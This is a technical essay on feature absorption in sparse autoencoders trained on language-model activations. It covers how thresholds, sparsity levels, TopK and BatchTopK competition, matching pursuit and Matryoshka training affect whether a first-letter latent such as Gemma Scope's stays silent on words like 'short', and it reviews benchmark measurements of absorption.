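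The S-latent could also be an AND gate that requires both f_S and another property q, which most S-words share. For example, it could read f_S + 0.5 f_q with a cut-off of 1.2. S-words with q reach 1.5 and make the latent fire, while those without it reach only 1. The missed words should then show a pattern. Chanin and colleagues describe the misses as seemingly arbitrary, which is weak evidence against a single missing property.

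### When the autoencoder is too sparse

The thresholds together determine L0, which researchers usually treat as a free choice between sparser and more accurate autoencoders. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) argues that L0 has a correct value, and that autoencoders which miss it learn the wrong directions.

In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's smallest experiment, five perpendicular features each occurred in 40 per cent of inputs, so an average input contained two. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then started another autoencoder at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each picked up a positive component of the first feature. When the researchers reversed the correlation, this component became negative.

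An autoencoder limited to too few active latents has to leave something out of its reconstruction. It can reduce its average error if each latent that fires also adds part of the features that usually occur with its own, or subtracts part of those that usually do not. In a larger experiment with 50 features and a correct L0 of 11, an autoencoder trained with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while one with the correct directions and the same L0 had an error of 4.88.

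A low L0 alone could lead latent 1085 to write some of the S-direction, because "short" always occurs with "starts with S". It could also give the S-latent a negative component along some property of "short" that is rare among S-words. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard this mixing as a form of feature hedging, so the S-latent's decoder vector should contain the negative component too.

The autoencoder that contains latent 6510 may well be too sparse in this sense. Its L0 is 59, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that for layers 5 and 12 of the same model, latents worked best as inputs to simple classifiers at an L0 of around 200. They tested over 100 classification tasks and let each classifier combine several latents.

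For first letters, Chanin and colleagues got the best scores from single letter latents in layers 0 to 12 at a lower L0, about 25 to 50, though they warn against treating this range as optimal because letters differ. The right L0 may also differ between latents. At an L0 of 750, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that some latents fired too often while others still fired too rarely. They suspect that JumpReLU autoencoders work better at a high L0 because each latent has its own threshold.

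Lowering the thresholds of a finished autoencoder would not correct the wrong directions it learned, because the encoder and decoder vectors would not change. Further training at the right L0 may not be enough either. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started with an L0 of 2 and gradually raised it to the correct 11, the autoencoder kept many wrong directions, whereas it learned the correct ones when they started at 20 and lowered it to 11.

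## Competition between features

Chanin and colleagues write that in absorption, specific latents "steal credit" from general ones, which suggests that latent 1085 somehow keeps latent 6510 from firing on "short". Whether that is possible depends on when the latents compete. In all sparse autoencoders, latents compete during training, and the outcome stays in the weights. In some, they also compete each time the encoder processes an activation. Older sparse coding methods, which have no trained encoder, subtract one latent's contribution before they compute the next.

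In the Gemma Scope case, latents don't compete during encoding. With ReLU or JumpReLU, a latent's output depends only on the input and the latent's own encoder vector, bias and threshold. Deleting the other 16,400 or so latents from the autoencoder would not change latent 6510's output on any word, so latent 1085 can't be silencing it on "short". In autoencoders with other nonlinearities, one latent firing could silence another.

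### Outranked latents in TopK autoencoders

A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest pre-activations on each input. The table shows invented values for k = 2.

| Latent | On "short" | On "sand" |
|---|---|---|
| The word's own latent | 3.0 (kept) | 2.5 (kept) |
| Topic of the surrounding text | 1.4 (kept) | 0.6 (dropped) |
| S-latent | 1.0 (dropped) | 1.0 (kept) |

The S-latent has the same pre-activation on "short" and "sand" but fires only on "sand". To fire, it must exceed the second-largest pre-activation among the other latents, which is 1.4 on "short" and 0.6 on "sand". The encoder needs no negative weight to produce the silence on "short". That silence may have little to do with the word itself, because the latent that takes the last place among the active latents detects the topic. The S-latent might well fire on "short" in a text about something else.

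Competition is easy to recognise in a trained autoencoder. The S-latent's pre-activation on "short" would be about as high as on other S-words, and the latent would fire if k were raised to 3 or the topic latent were removed before the ranking. The ablations that Chanin and colleagues ran would not reveal competition, because they set an output to zero after the encoder has ranked the latents.

Zhu and colleagues show that, among all nonnegative lists with at most k nonzero outputs, keeping the k largest values gives the list closest to the pre-activations. On "short", dropping the 1.0 adds 1.00 to the squared distance, while dropping the 1.4 would add 1.96. But closeness to the pre-activations guarantees an accurate reconstruction only under further conditions, such as perpendicular decoder vectors. If two latents write overlapping directions, TopK may keep both, and the reconstruction then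 includes the shared part twice.

An outranked latent also gets no gradient from the input on which TopK dropped it. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) describes an extra loss term, usual in TopK autoencoders, that is meant to help latents that never fire. The term trains a group of these dead latents, usually 512, to reconstruct what the active latents left out. It does not help the S-latent on "short", because the S-latent fires on "sand" and so is not dead. As with a threshold miss, the "short" latent could then learn to write the missing f_S, and the result would look like absorption even though the S-latent's encoder vector has no exception for "short".

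Latents can also compete by sharing a fixed total. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur and colleagues (2025) argue that each autoencoder design assumes something about how concepts are arranged, and that one can choose a design to suit the concepts. They designed SpaDE for concepts that a flat boundary can't separate and that need different numbers of latents. SpaDE scores latents by distance, then applies sparsemax, which subtracts the same amount from every score and sets negative results to zero, choosing the amount so that the outputs add up to 1.

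With scores of 3.0, 1.4 and 1.0, sparsemax subtracts 2.0 from each, so only the top latent fires. With scores of 1.0 and 0.6, it subtracts 0.3, and the outputs are 0.7 and 0.3. An S-latent with a score of 1.0 would therefore fire on a word that has no strong latent of its own but stay silent on a word that has one. The nonlinearity causes this pattern, which is also the pattern expected from absorption.

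### BatchTopK

TopK keeps k outputs for every activation, as if all activations contained the same number of features. BatchTopK lets the number vary by keeping the n × k largest outputs across a batch of n activations. Bussmann and colleagues used batches of 4,096 activations, so with k = 32 the autoencoder keeps 131,072 outputs per batch. Some activations had a single active latent and others had more than 80.

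Within one batch, this rule keeps every output above a common threshold and sets every output below it to zero, whichever latent or input it comes from. If the S-latent has a pre-activation of 1.0 on both "short" and "sand", it fires on both or on neither, except when the threshold falls exactly on a tie. The outranking in the table therefore can't happen. The threshold changes a little between batches, but a single latent hardly affects it.

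After training, Bussmann and colleagues take the smallest positive output that survives in each batch and fix the threshold at the average over many batches. The finished autoencoder applies JumpReLU with this one threshold for all latents, so they no longer compete at encoding. Gemma Scope's latents don't compete at encoding either, but each has its own threshold.

This helps interpret the BatchTopK experiment with twelve perpendicular features, for which Chanin and colleagues report a clear absorption pattern. Elsewhere in the same appendix, the parent's encoder vector has a negative weight on the child as part of that pattern.

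Every feature had a strength of 1, so a clean latent for the parent would output 1 whether or not the child was present. No single cut-off could silence it only when the child was present, so the encoder vector had to produce the exception.

The paper gives two values for k in this experiment, 2 in the text and 12 in the figure caption. If the autoencoder had one latent per feature, the correct value must be 2, because with k = 12 all twelve latents could fire on every input and nothing would make the autoencoder sparse.

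With k = 2, a clean autoencoder had to leave out an average of 0.14 features per input, because the average input contained 2.14. Each omitted feature added a squared error of 1, which absorption avoids. With k = 3, the clean and absorbing solutions would both reconstruct every input perfectly, so training would not favor either.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later proved that a clean autoencoder is not a local minimum of the reconstruction error when its L0 is below the true number of active features. The BatchTopK experiment meets this condition. Repeating it with k = 3 would show whether BatchTopK still leads to absorption when k is large enough for every active feature to fire.

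### Competition during training

Latents that can't affect each other's outputs still affect each other's training, because they all contribute to one reconstruction. If the output of latent i rises slightly, the squared error changes at a rate of

−2 d_i · (a − â)

where d_i is the latent's decoder vector. Training therefore raises the output where the reconstruction has too little of d_i and lowers it where other latents already write too much.

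If an S-latent still outputs 1 on "short", and a "short" latent has begun to write 0.3 f_S along with f_short, the reconstruction contains 1.3 f_S, which is 0.3 too much. To lower the S-latent's output on "short", gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the activation, f_S + f_short, from the S-latent's encoder vector. This also lowers its output on "sand", where the reconstruction now contains too little f_S. The next update on "sand" corrects this by adding a small multiple of f_S + f_sand to the same vector.

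Over many updates, the changes along f_S roughly cancel, while the subtractions along f_short add up. Training spreads the additions over the directions of all the S-words on which the latent fires, so the additions along any one of them, such as f_sand, are small. The S-latent ends up with a clearly negative weight on f_short and, at most, slightly positive weights on the directions of other words.

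Latents 6510 and 1085 may well have competed for "short" in this sense. But the finished encoder does not use the error a − â, through which one latent influences another during training. If training made the two latents exclusive, their weights and thresholds must encode that exclusivity.

### Explaining away

Sparse coding, from which sparse autoencoders derive, works without an encoder. It takes a fixed set of decoder vectors, which are known as atoms and together form a dictionary D, and searches for the best outputs z separately for each activation:

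minimise ‖a − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here one latent's output can depend directly on another's. Matching pursuit, a simple approximate method, shows this most clearly. It starts with a residual equal to the activation and repeats four operations:

1. Take the dot product of the residual with every atom.
2. Choose the atom with the largest dot product.
3. Add that dot product to the atom's output.
4. Subtract the atom, multiplied by the same number, from the residual.

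Suppose the dictionary has two atoms, f_S and the absorbing atom (f_S + f_short)/√2. The activation is f_S + f_short.

| Step | Residual | Product with f_S | Product with absorbing atom | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f_S + f_short | 1.00 | 1.41 | Absorbing atom outputs 1.41 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing left to explain |

On "short", the absorbing atom accounts for the whole input, so the S-atom outputs zero. On "sand", the dot product is 1.00 with the S-atom and 0.71 with the absorbing atom, so matching pursuit chooses the S-atom. The remainder, f_sand, is perpendicular to both atoms. The S-atom therefore fires on "sand" but not on "short", even though it reads only f_S and has no built-in exception for "short".

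This is generally called explaining away, because once one cause accounts for the evidence, there is less reason to assume another. People probably mean this when they say that the "short" latent takes over from the S-latent.

Explaining away does not account for the absorbing atom itself. When f_S and f_short are separate atoms in the dictionary, matching pursuit picks one and then the other, and both output 1. The S-atom stays silent only if the other atom already contributes f_S to the reconstruction.

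Whether the S-atom stays silent also depends on the strength of the parent. If the activation is 1.2 f_S + f_short, the absorbing atom still comes first, but it leaves a residual of 0.1 f_S − 0.1 f_short, and the S-atom then outputs 0.1. The parent's latent supplies a small correction, as in partial absorption.

An encoder that took both dot products at once, without subtracting anything, would output 1 and 1.41 and write 2 f_S + f_short. A trained encoder can avoid this by doing the subtraction in advance. In an untied autoencoder, the "short" latent can write the absorbing atom but read √2 f_short, so that its output is √2 (f_short · a). If we subtract what it writes and then read f_S, we get

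f_S · (a − (f_short · a)(f_S + f_short)) = (f_S − f_short) · a

This is the encoder vector with a weight of −1 on f_short. The negative weight therefore has the same effect as explaining away, but it acts on the activation instead of the other latent's output. The two methods give the same result as long as the "short" latent's pre-activation is not negative. If an activation contained −0.2 f_short, the "short" latent would output zero and explaining away would subtract nothing, but the negative weight would still raise the S-latent's pre-activation by 0.2.

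### Lateral inhibition

Matching pursuit handles one atom at a time. The locally competitive algorithm, another method for sparse coding, updates all latents together. Each latent has an internal state u_i, and its output z_i is what remains of u_i after a threshold. The state changes over time according to

τ du_i/dt = d_i · a − u_i − Σ_{j≠i} (d_i · d_j) z_j

where τ sets the speed. The sum is called lateral inhibition, after the way neighbouring nerve cells suppress each other. An active latent lowers the state of every other latent in proportion to its own output and to the overlap between their decoder vectors.

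The two atoms from before have an overlap of 0.71. Once the absorbing latent outputs 1.41 on "short", the S-latent's state settles at 1 − 0.71 × 1.41 = 0. A latent for the topic of the text would have no effect on the S-latent, however strongly it fired, if their decoder vectors were perpendicular. In a TopK autoencoder, the same latent could silence the S-latent, because TopK compares only the sizes of pre-activations.

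Zhu and colleagues derive common encoders from a closely related iteration, the proximal gradient method. With a step size of 1, decoder vectors of length one and no bias, each round replaces z_i with the thresholded value of

d_i · a − Σ_{j≠i} (d_i · d_j) z_j

All outputs start at zero, so there is no inhibition in the first round. In the example, with a threshold of zero, the S-latent's output on "short" is 1 after the first round, then 0, 0.5, 0 and 0.25, and keeps shrinking towards zero.

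Zhu and colleagues show that ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK encoders each correspond to only the first round, with learned weights in place of the decoder vectors. An ordinary sparse autoencoder therefore stops before lateral inhibition begins, and only its learned weights can make up for the missing rounds.

### The amortisation gap

Amortised inference replaces a separate search for each input with a single trained encoder, so most of the computation happens once, during training. The encoder is much faster than the search but may give worse answers, and this shortfall is called the amortisation gap. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap disappears only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to find an optimal code for each activation.

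*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that the usual encoder, with one linear layer and a ReLU, cannot recover every combination of active features when there are more features than dimensions and two or more can be active at once. The proof assumes conditions under which an exact search could recover every combination.

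When there are more features than dimensions, the latents cannot each read their own feature without interference from the others. For example, three unit directions in a plane, spaced 120 degrees apart, satisfy f₃ = −f₁ − f₂. The first latent should output 1 when feature 1 is present, alone or with either of the others, so its encoder vector w must satisfy w · f₁ = 1, w · f₂ = 0 and w · f₃ = 0. But the first two conditions imply w · f₃ = −1, which contradicts the third. The general proof uses the same argument in matrix form.

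If each encoder vector equals its feature's direction, the first two latents output only 0.5 each when features 1 and 2 are both present. Matching pursuit also starts with 0.5, but it selects the same atoms again in later steps, so both outputs approach 1.

This theorem concerns a different problem from the silent S-latent. It is about getting exact outputs on every allowed combination of features, and O'Neill and colleagues stress that it is a worst-case result, compatible with good recovery on typical data. It also requires superposition, which the first toy experiment on absorption did not have. The four features in that experiment were perpendicular in a 50-dimensional space, so a linear encoder could have read all of them exactly.

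The absorbing autoencoder in that experiment also had almost no amortisation gap. With one decoder vector along f_S and the other along f_S + f_short, it can reconstruct f_S + f_short exactly only by leaving the S-latent at zero, so a perfect search over the same decoder vectors would give the same answer as the encoder.

One could check whether this also holds for Gemma Scope by using inference-time optimisation, a method O'Neill and colleagues test. It keeps a trained decoder, discards the encoder, and searches for the best latent activations on each input. If latent 6510 stayed silent on "short" under this method, the decoder vectors would explain its silence; if it fired, the encoder would. Silence seems more likely, because latent 1085 already writes about as much of the S-direction as latent 6510 writes on other words.

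Experiments by O'Neill and colleagues show that the gap matters in general. In their basic setting, they compressed 16 features into 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. When the methods had to learn both the decoder and the outputs, the outputs from sparse coding correlated with the true ones over 10 per cent better than an autoencoder's did. But the features were uncorrelated, so none was a parent or child of another, and the experiment could not show absorption.

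O'Neill and colleagues also trained three kinds of encoder on layer 9 of GPT-2 small: a standard ReLU encoder, one with an additional hidden layer, and a locally competitive algorithm with 100 steps of inference per batch. A language model then described 500 latents from each encoder and used its descriptions to predict when the latents would fire. The median F1 score was about 0.6 for both the standard encoder and the locally competitive algorithm, and 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer. O'Neill and colleagues think the locally competitive algorithm did poorly because they had not tuned it well.

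These scores are weak evidence about exceptions, because the test used only a handful of examples for each latent. It could reveal an S-latent that misses "short" only if one of those examples contained "short". O'Neill and colleagues also left TopK and JumpReLU for future work, so they did not measure the gap for the type of autoencoder that contains latent 6510.

### Matching-pursuit autoencoders

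In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa and colleagues (2025) found that more competition at encoding reduced absorption in a toy setting, whereas it should have made absorption worse if competition were the cause. Their autoencoder, MP-SAE, uses matching pursuit as its encoder and learns its atoms in training. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, a shorter paper on the same design, reports that MP-SAE also learned hierarchical features from images of handwritten digits.

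Costa and colleagues created artificial data from 20 features in a two-level hierarchy, with 11 parents, three of which had three children each. When features at the same level overlapped only slightly, ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders showed absorption, and their decoder vectors for children pointed partly towards the parents. A Matryoshka autoencoder, which trains each of several nested groups of latents to reconstruct the input on its own, kept parents and children apart but introduced negative overlaps between siblings that the true features did not have. MP-SAE recovered the correct overlaps within and between levels, but its results deteriorated too when the overlap within levels was high.

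Costa and colleagues attribute this to the subtraction at each step, which leaves the residual perpendicular to the atom just chosen. If the parent's atom is chosen first, the subtraction removes the parent's direction, and the child's atom learns only from what is left.

That account depends on the order, since an absorbing atom would come before the parent's. A short calculation suggests why training might still settle on clean atoms. Take perpendicular features of strength 1, a parent's atom f_S and a child's atom proportional to f_short + δ f_S, and allow two steps. For any δ between 0 and 1, matching pursuit picks the child's atom first when both features are present, and the squared error after the second step is

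δ²(1 − δ)² / (1 + δ²)²

This error is zero for a clean atom (δ = 0) and for full absorption (δ = 1), but 0.04 at δ = 0.5. A child's atom that picks up a little of the parent's direction therefore increases the error, and training pushes it back toward δ = 0. With a linear encoder and an L1 penalty, the loss falls continuously from δ = 0 to δ = 1, so nothing keeps the autoencoder at the clean solution. The calculation assumes enough steps to represent every feature in the input. With only one step per input, the clean atoms would leave out a whole feature, and absorption would again have the lower error.

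Explaining away also appeared in trained models. On activations from vision models, MP-SAE learned dictionaries whose atoms overlapped more than those of standard autoencoders, but the atoms it selected for the same input overlapped less. Selecting one atom leaves little in the residual for a similar atom to explain.

The toy comparison concerns decoder vectors, so it does not directly show which latents fire on which inputs. Costa and colleagues also caution that matching pursuit is greedy (it never reconsiders a choice) and may not suit features without a hierarchy. They worked mostly on vision and vision-language models. A first-letter test on a language model would show whether an S-latent in a matching pursuit autoencoder fires on "short".

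## What trained sparse autoencoders show

Researchers have measured absorption in hundreds of autoencoders trained on language models, nearly always by looking at what the latents write. These measurements show how common absorption is and which training choices affect it. They are less useful for explaining why a general latent stays silent, because that depends on its encoder vector and cut-off.

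### Counting absorbed words

The absorption rate that Chanin and colleagues defined is a count of words. They compute it separately for each letter:

1. They identify the letter's main latents with their test for feature splits, which uses k-sparse probes (linear classifiers that may use only k latents). A clean split, such as lowercase and capital "L", therefore doesn't count as absorption.
2. They collect the words that the ordinary linear probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
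3. For each of these words, they estimate how much every other latent matters for spelling. They use integrated gradients, which approximates an ablation by adding up the model's sensitivity to a latent as its output goes from zero to its actual value.
4. They count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next one.

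The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly. If a letter has more than 200 missed words, a random 200 are tested. Suppose the probe classifies 1,000 S-words correctly, the S-latent misses 300 of them, and 40 of the 200 tested are absorbed. Scaling up to all 300 missed words gives an estimated 60 absorbed words, and a rate of 6 per cent.

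Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, and describe each as the rough midpoint of a range that gives similar results. For the gap between the two largest effects, that range is 0.5 to 3.0. Latent 1085 passes easily on "short". The similarity threshold mostly saves computing time, since absorbing latents typically have a similarity of 0.05 to 0.15.

Chanin and colleagues consider the rate an underestimate because it excludes words where several latents each contribute part of f_S and words where the main latent still fires weakly.

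The rate also stops working in the later layers of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, numbered 0 to 25. The model predicts the letter at the end of the prompt, several tokens after the word, so attention has to carry the spelling information there. Chanin and colleagues replaced activations at different layers and positions in a sample prompt and recorded how the answer changed, a method called activation patching. They found that the information moved at around layer 18. After that, switching off a latent at the word's position hardly affects the answer, so the measured rate would be close to zero even if absorption were common. They therefore report results only for layers 0 to 17.

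### Where absorption occurs

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested. Most were Gemma Scope autoencoders with JumpReLU and about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. The absorption rate was higher in wider autoencoders and in sparser ones. It varied a lot between letters but showed no obvious pattern across layers.

They also trained their own autoencoders on the early layers of two other small models. The Qwen2 0.5B autoencoders used an L1 penalty and had an L0 between 25 and 50. Some of the Llama 3.2 1B autoencoders used an L1 penalty, with an L0 between 27 and 110, and the others used TopK. All three groups showed absorption, although the sample was small.

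Absorption also occurs in autoencoders with ReLU and an L1 penalty, which have no learned threshold and whose latents don't compete at encoding. Neither a learned threshold nor such competition is therefore necessary for absorption. The remaining explanations are a weaker shared direction or other components that the encoder weighs against that direction.

The effects of width and sparsity are less informative, because training could produce either effect through encoder weights or, at least partly, through thresholds. A wider autoencoder has more latents for single words, so more of them could absorb the letter. A sparser one benefits more from leaving a latent silent.

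### Most missed words are not absorbed

Absorption explains only some of the silence. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that 19 per cent of the tokens missed by a letter's latent were absorbed. It counts a missed token as absorbed only if another latent fires instead.

Some of the other misses seem to come from a weak shared direction. The study examined Indonesian verbs that a probe classified correctly but the letter's latent missed. Only 1 of 84 verbs with the prefix "ber-" and 6 of 243 with "meN-" were absorbed, about 2 per cent in total. The study attributes the misses to the language model's weak encoding of these verbs' first letter. This is the best evidence so far that a probe can succeed on a word whose shared direction is too weak to activate the latent.

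However, a generally strict cut-off doesn't explain the absorbed words. Across autoencoders, the absorption rate correlated at only 0.15 with the share of a letter's tokens that the main latent missed. The correlation was 0.95 when the study counted only misses on which another latent associated with the letter fired, leaving out latents that were purely special cases of the main one. The 0.95 is partly built in, because absorption requires another latent to fire. The 0.15 is more useful because it means autoencoders whose letter latents miss many words don't reliably have more absorption.

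The same study also found that absorbing latents usually overlap with the letter's latent instead of lying inside it, which casts doubt on the parent-and-child picture. For example, a latent for "st" can fire in place of the letter's latent. In toy experiments, absorption was weaker when the child could occur without the parent, so overlapping latents probably absorb less completely.

In a TopK autoencoder with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, a letter had about 79 absorbing latents, and 26 of them accounted for half of the absorbed tokens. That many exceptions could still fit into one encoder vector. If each absorbing latent corresponds to one direction, 79 exceptions would leave the encoder vector with a cosine similarity to the shared direction f_S of 0.67 if those directions were eight times as strong as f_S, and 0.11 if they were only as strong. TopK competition at encoding may also have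 caused some of the misses.

### Replacing ablation with projection

*SAEBench* measures absorption without ablations, so its test also works in late layers. In *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) ran the test on all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B.

The test finds the main latents in almost the same way, then compares what the latents write with what the activation contains. For each word, let M be the total that the main latents write along the probe direction p, and A the total from all other latents that write a positive amount. If the probe classifies the word correctly and M is less than the activation's own projection, a · p, the word's score is

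A / (A + M)

Otherwise the score is zero. *SAEBench* averages the scores over all words that the probe classifies correctly and publishes one minus that average, so a higher published number means less absorption.

The table compares the two measures on invented cases. In each, the activation contains one unit of the probe direction.

| Case | Main latents write | Other latents write | Two largest ablation effects | Counts towards absorption rate? | Projection score |
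|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One absorbing latent | 0 | 1.0 | 6.0 and 0.4 | Yes | 1.0 |
| Two equal absorbing latents | 0 | 0.5 + 0.5 | 3.0 and 3.0 | No | 1.0 |
| Partial absorption | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4.8 and 1.2 | No | 0.8 |
| Small overlaps | 0.9 | 0.1 in total | 5.4 and 0.2 | No | 0.1 |

The projection score includes cases that the absorption rate leaves out, but it can also count chance overlaps as absorption. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.017. Suppose 60 unrelated latents fire on a word as strongly as the S-latent does. Those with a positive overlap would together write about 0.5 units along the probe, while the S-latent, with a similarity of 0.6, writes 0.6. The negative overlaps would cancel the 0.5, but the score leaves them out. On a word where M fell just short of a · p, the score would be about 0.45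 without any absorption.

Chance overlaps can't explain the main trend, because they should increase with the number of active latents, whereas *SAEBench* finds less absorption at a higher L0. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes an autoencoder with shuffled decoder vectors among its controls on synthetic data. The same control with letters could show how much chance overlaps matter, since any absorption score it received would come from chance.

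Papers also differ in how they describe the test. *SAEBench* lists a minimum cosine similarity of −1 and a minimum share of zero for absorbing latents, which exclude nothing. Zhu and colleagues describe the same benchmark with minimums of 0.025 and 0.4. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a fractional score, like the one above, and a second score that counts "full absorption", where the main latents have outputs below 10⁻⁸ and one other latent supplies at least 40 per cent of the projection. Comparing numbers between papers is risky without checking which score each paper used.

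### Scores by architecture

*SAEBench* trained seven kinds of autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using the same data in the same order. With 65,000 latents, the ranking on absorption was fairly clear:

- Matryoshka autoencoders with BatchTopK had the least absorption, especially at an L0 of 40 to 200. Above 200 they often lost their advantage.
- ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty had the most.
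- TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated and p-annealing autoencoders came in between. p-annealing, which gradually changes the penalty during training from L1 towards L0, consistently did better than Gated.

*SAEBench* reports a 30 to 40 per cent advantage for hierarchical designs on absorption and one related test. Increasing the number of latents made absorption worse in every design, but only slightly in Matryoshka autoencoders. Gemma Scope autoencoders also got worse as they grew from 16,000 to a million latents.

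The patterns differed on Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model. *SAEBench* suggests that such a model may not represent spelling robustly enough for the test. If so, the shared direction would be weak in more of its missed words.

Newer designs haven't changed the ranking much. *C²R* (2026) adds a training term that encourages latents to behave consistently across samples. It reports less absorption than TopK, BatchTopK and OrtSAE, which penalises overlap between latents, but it sets Matryoshka autoencoders aside because they reconstruct less accurately. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses artificial data with known features, Matryoshka autoencoders matched the true features most closely despite poor reconstruction. Their good absorption scores are therefore less likely to be an accident of the first-letter test.

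The ranking is evidence against a weak shared direction being the main cause of absorption. All seven designs received the same activations, so f_S was equally strong in "short" for each. If one design's S-latent fires on a word that another's misses, the difference must come from the autoencoder. The published scores are averages, though, so they don't show which words each design misses. A direct test would be to list the words that a BatchTopK latent misses and check how many make the Matryoshka latent fire.

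### What Matryoshka training changes

Each nested group of latents in a Matryoshka autoencoder has to reconstruct the activation on its own. In the baselines for *C²R*, the smallest group contains 1/32 of all latents. In an autoencoder with 65,536 latents, that group would have 2,048, which is probably enough for the letters but not for most individual words.

This makes exceptions expensive. Suppose that the S-latent is in the small group and the "short" latent isn't. If the S-latent's encoder vector is f_S − δ f_short, the small group leaves out δ f_S on "short", which adds a squared error of δ². In the idealised proof of absorption, the exception saved λδ in sparsity penalty and cost nothing. Counting the penalty once, the change in loss is now

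p₁₁(δ² − λδ)

where p₁₁ is again the probability of "short". The loss is lowest at δ = λ/2. With the toy experiment's λ of 0.00003, that is practically zero, whereas without the small group the best value was 1.

But the small group has too few latents for its features, so feature hedging should give the S-latent a slightly positive encoder weight on f_short. In an ordinary autoencoder trained on the same activations, the weight should be negative. No published result appears to compare the two weights.

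Absorption still occurs in trained Matryoshka autoencoders. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, trained them with 4,096 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Subtracting their scores from 100 gives an absorption of 9.2 per cent at an L0 of 20, 2.6 per cent at 40 and about 1 per cent at 80 and 160. A tight limit on active latents can evidently still favour absorption, perhaps because the small groups of latents also have to leave something out.

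Adding a loss that penalizes the general latent for staying silent reduces absorption, which supports the view that absorption comes from the training objective. The results don't show where the exception is stored, because the extra loss could discourage a negative weight or a high threshold equally well.

A variant in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) comes closer to testing the encoder. It takes 197 core latents from earlier autoencoders and freezes their encoder vectors while the rest of a new autoencoder trains. On Gemma-2-2B, absorption was no higher than in an ordinary Matryoshka autoencoder. This fits the idea that exceptions are negative encoder weights, since the frozen vectors could not acquire new ones. The evidence is weak, because the frozen vectors may already contain exceptions and the core latents in the main version were also exempt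 from the sparsity limit. A version without that exemption showed similar trends overall.

### Masking words in the training text

Narayanaswamy and colleagues changed the training text instead of the autoencoder's design. Before the language model read the text, they replaced each token, with probability 0.3, with "...", and they trained the autoencoder on the resulting activations. They hoped to separate features that usually occur together, so that the autoencoder would be less likely to merge them.

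The table gives absorption in per cent, again as 100 minus the published score. All the autoencoders are Matryoshka autoencoders with 4,096 latents.

| L0 | Gemma-2-2B, no masking | Gemma-2-2B, masking | Pythia-160M, no masking | Pythia-160M, masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.2 | 5.4 | 13.9 | 11.5 |
| 40 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 8.4 | 6.6 |
| 80 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| 160 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

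Masking reduced absorption at every L0 on Pythia. On Gemma, it reduced absorption in the two sparsest autoencoders but increased it in the other two. The paper gives no error bars, so it is hard to say whether the increase from 1.0 to 2.7 is real. On Pythia at an L0 of 20, raising the masking probability to 0.5 lowered absorption further, to 10.4 per cent, but also lowered the share of activation variance the autoencoder explained from 72.2 to 69.5 per cent.

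The intended explanation doesn't fit first letters very well. Masking "short" removes the word and its first letter together, and every "short" that remains still starts with S, so the child feature ("short") never occurs without the parent ("starts with S"). In the idealised proof, masking 30 per cent of tokens would reduce both p₁₁ and the probability of the parent alone by 30 per cent. A smaller p₁₁ reduces the saving from absorption, but nothing offsets that saving, so full absorption would still have the lowest loss.

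The activation at "short" contains information from earlier words, and masking some of those words makes this information more varied. An S-latent that relied on typical contexts might then learn to respond to the letter more directly.

The improvement from masking may also come simply from more latents being active at unmasked positions. BatchTopK limits only the average number of active latents, so if masked positions use few, the others can use more. If masked positions used 5 latents on average under a limit of 20, the remaining 70 per cent of positions could use (20 − 0.3 × 5)/0.7, or about 26. Judging by the results without masking, an L0 of 26 would give an absorption of around 6.6 per cent on Gemma and 11.7 per cent on Pythia, which would account for most of the improvement at an L0 of 20.

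The 5 is a guess, and one result counts against this idea. More active latents should improve the reconstruction, but at an L0 of 20 masking made it slightly worse on both models. Reporting L0 on ordinary text alone would show whether the idea is right. The experiment shows that the training data affect absorption, but not whether they do so by changing encoder weights.

### Looking for absorption without a probe

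Most features, unlike first letters, have no list of words on which a latent should fire, so researchers have tried to detect absorption from the latents alone. One attempt used two expected signs of absorption. The S-latent and the "short" latent both write f_S, so switching off either should affect some of the same latents in a later layer. The two latents should also never fire on the same token.

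The experiment used two Gemma Scope autoencoders at different layers of Gemma-2-2B. The researchers switched off latents in the earlier autoencoder and recorded the changes in all the latents of the later one, which gave each earlier latent a list of effects. They then searched for pairs of earlier latents that had similar lists but had not fired together in about a million prompts.

The method didn't work. Some of the pairs it found seemed unrelated, and some fired together once the researchers wrote a suitable prompt. Others were latents for single words, such as "Barack" and "Obama", which have similar effects and can't fire on the same token, but neither has absorbed the other. The similarity scores didn't separate absorption from other cases, and apparent examples of absorption had both high and low scores.

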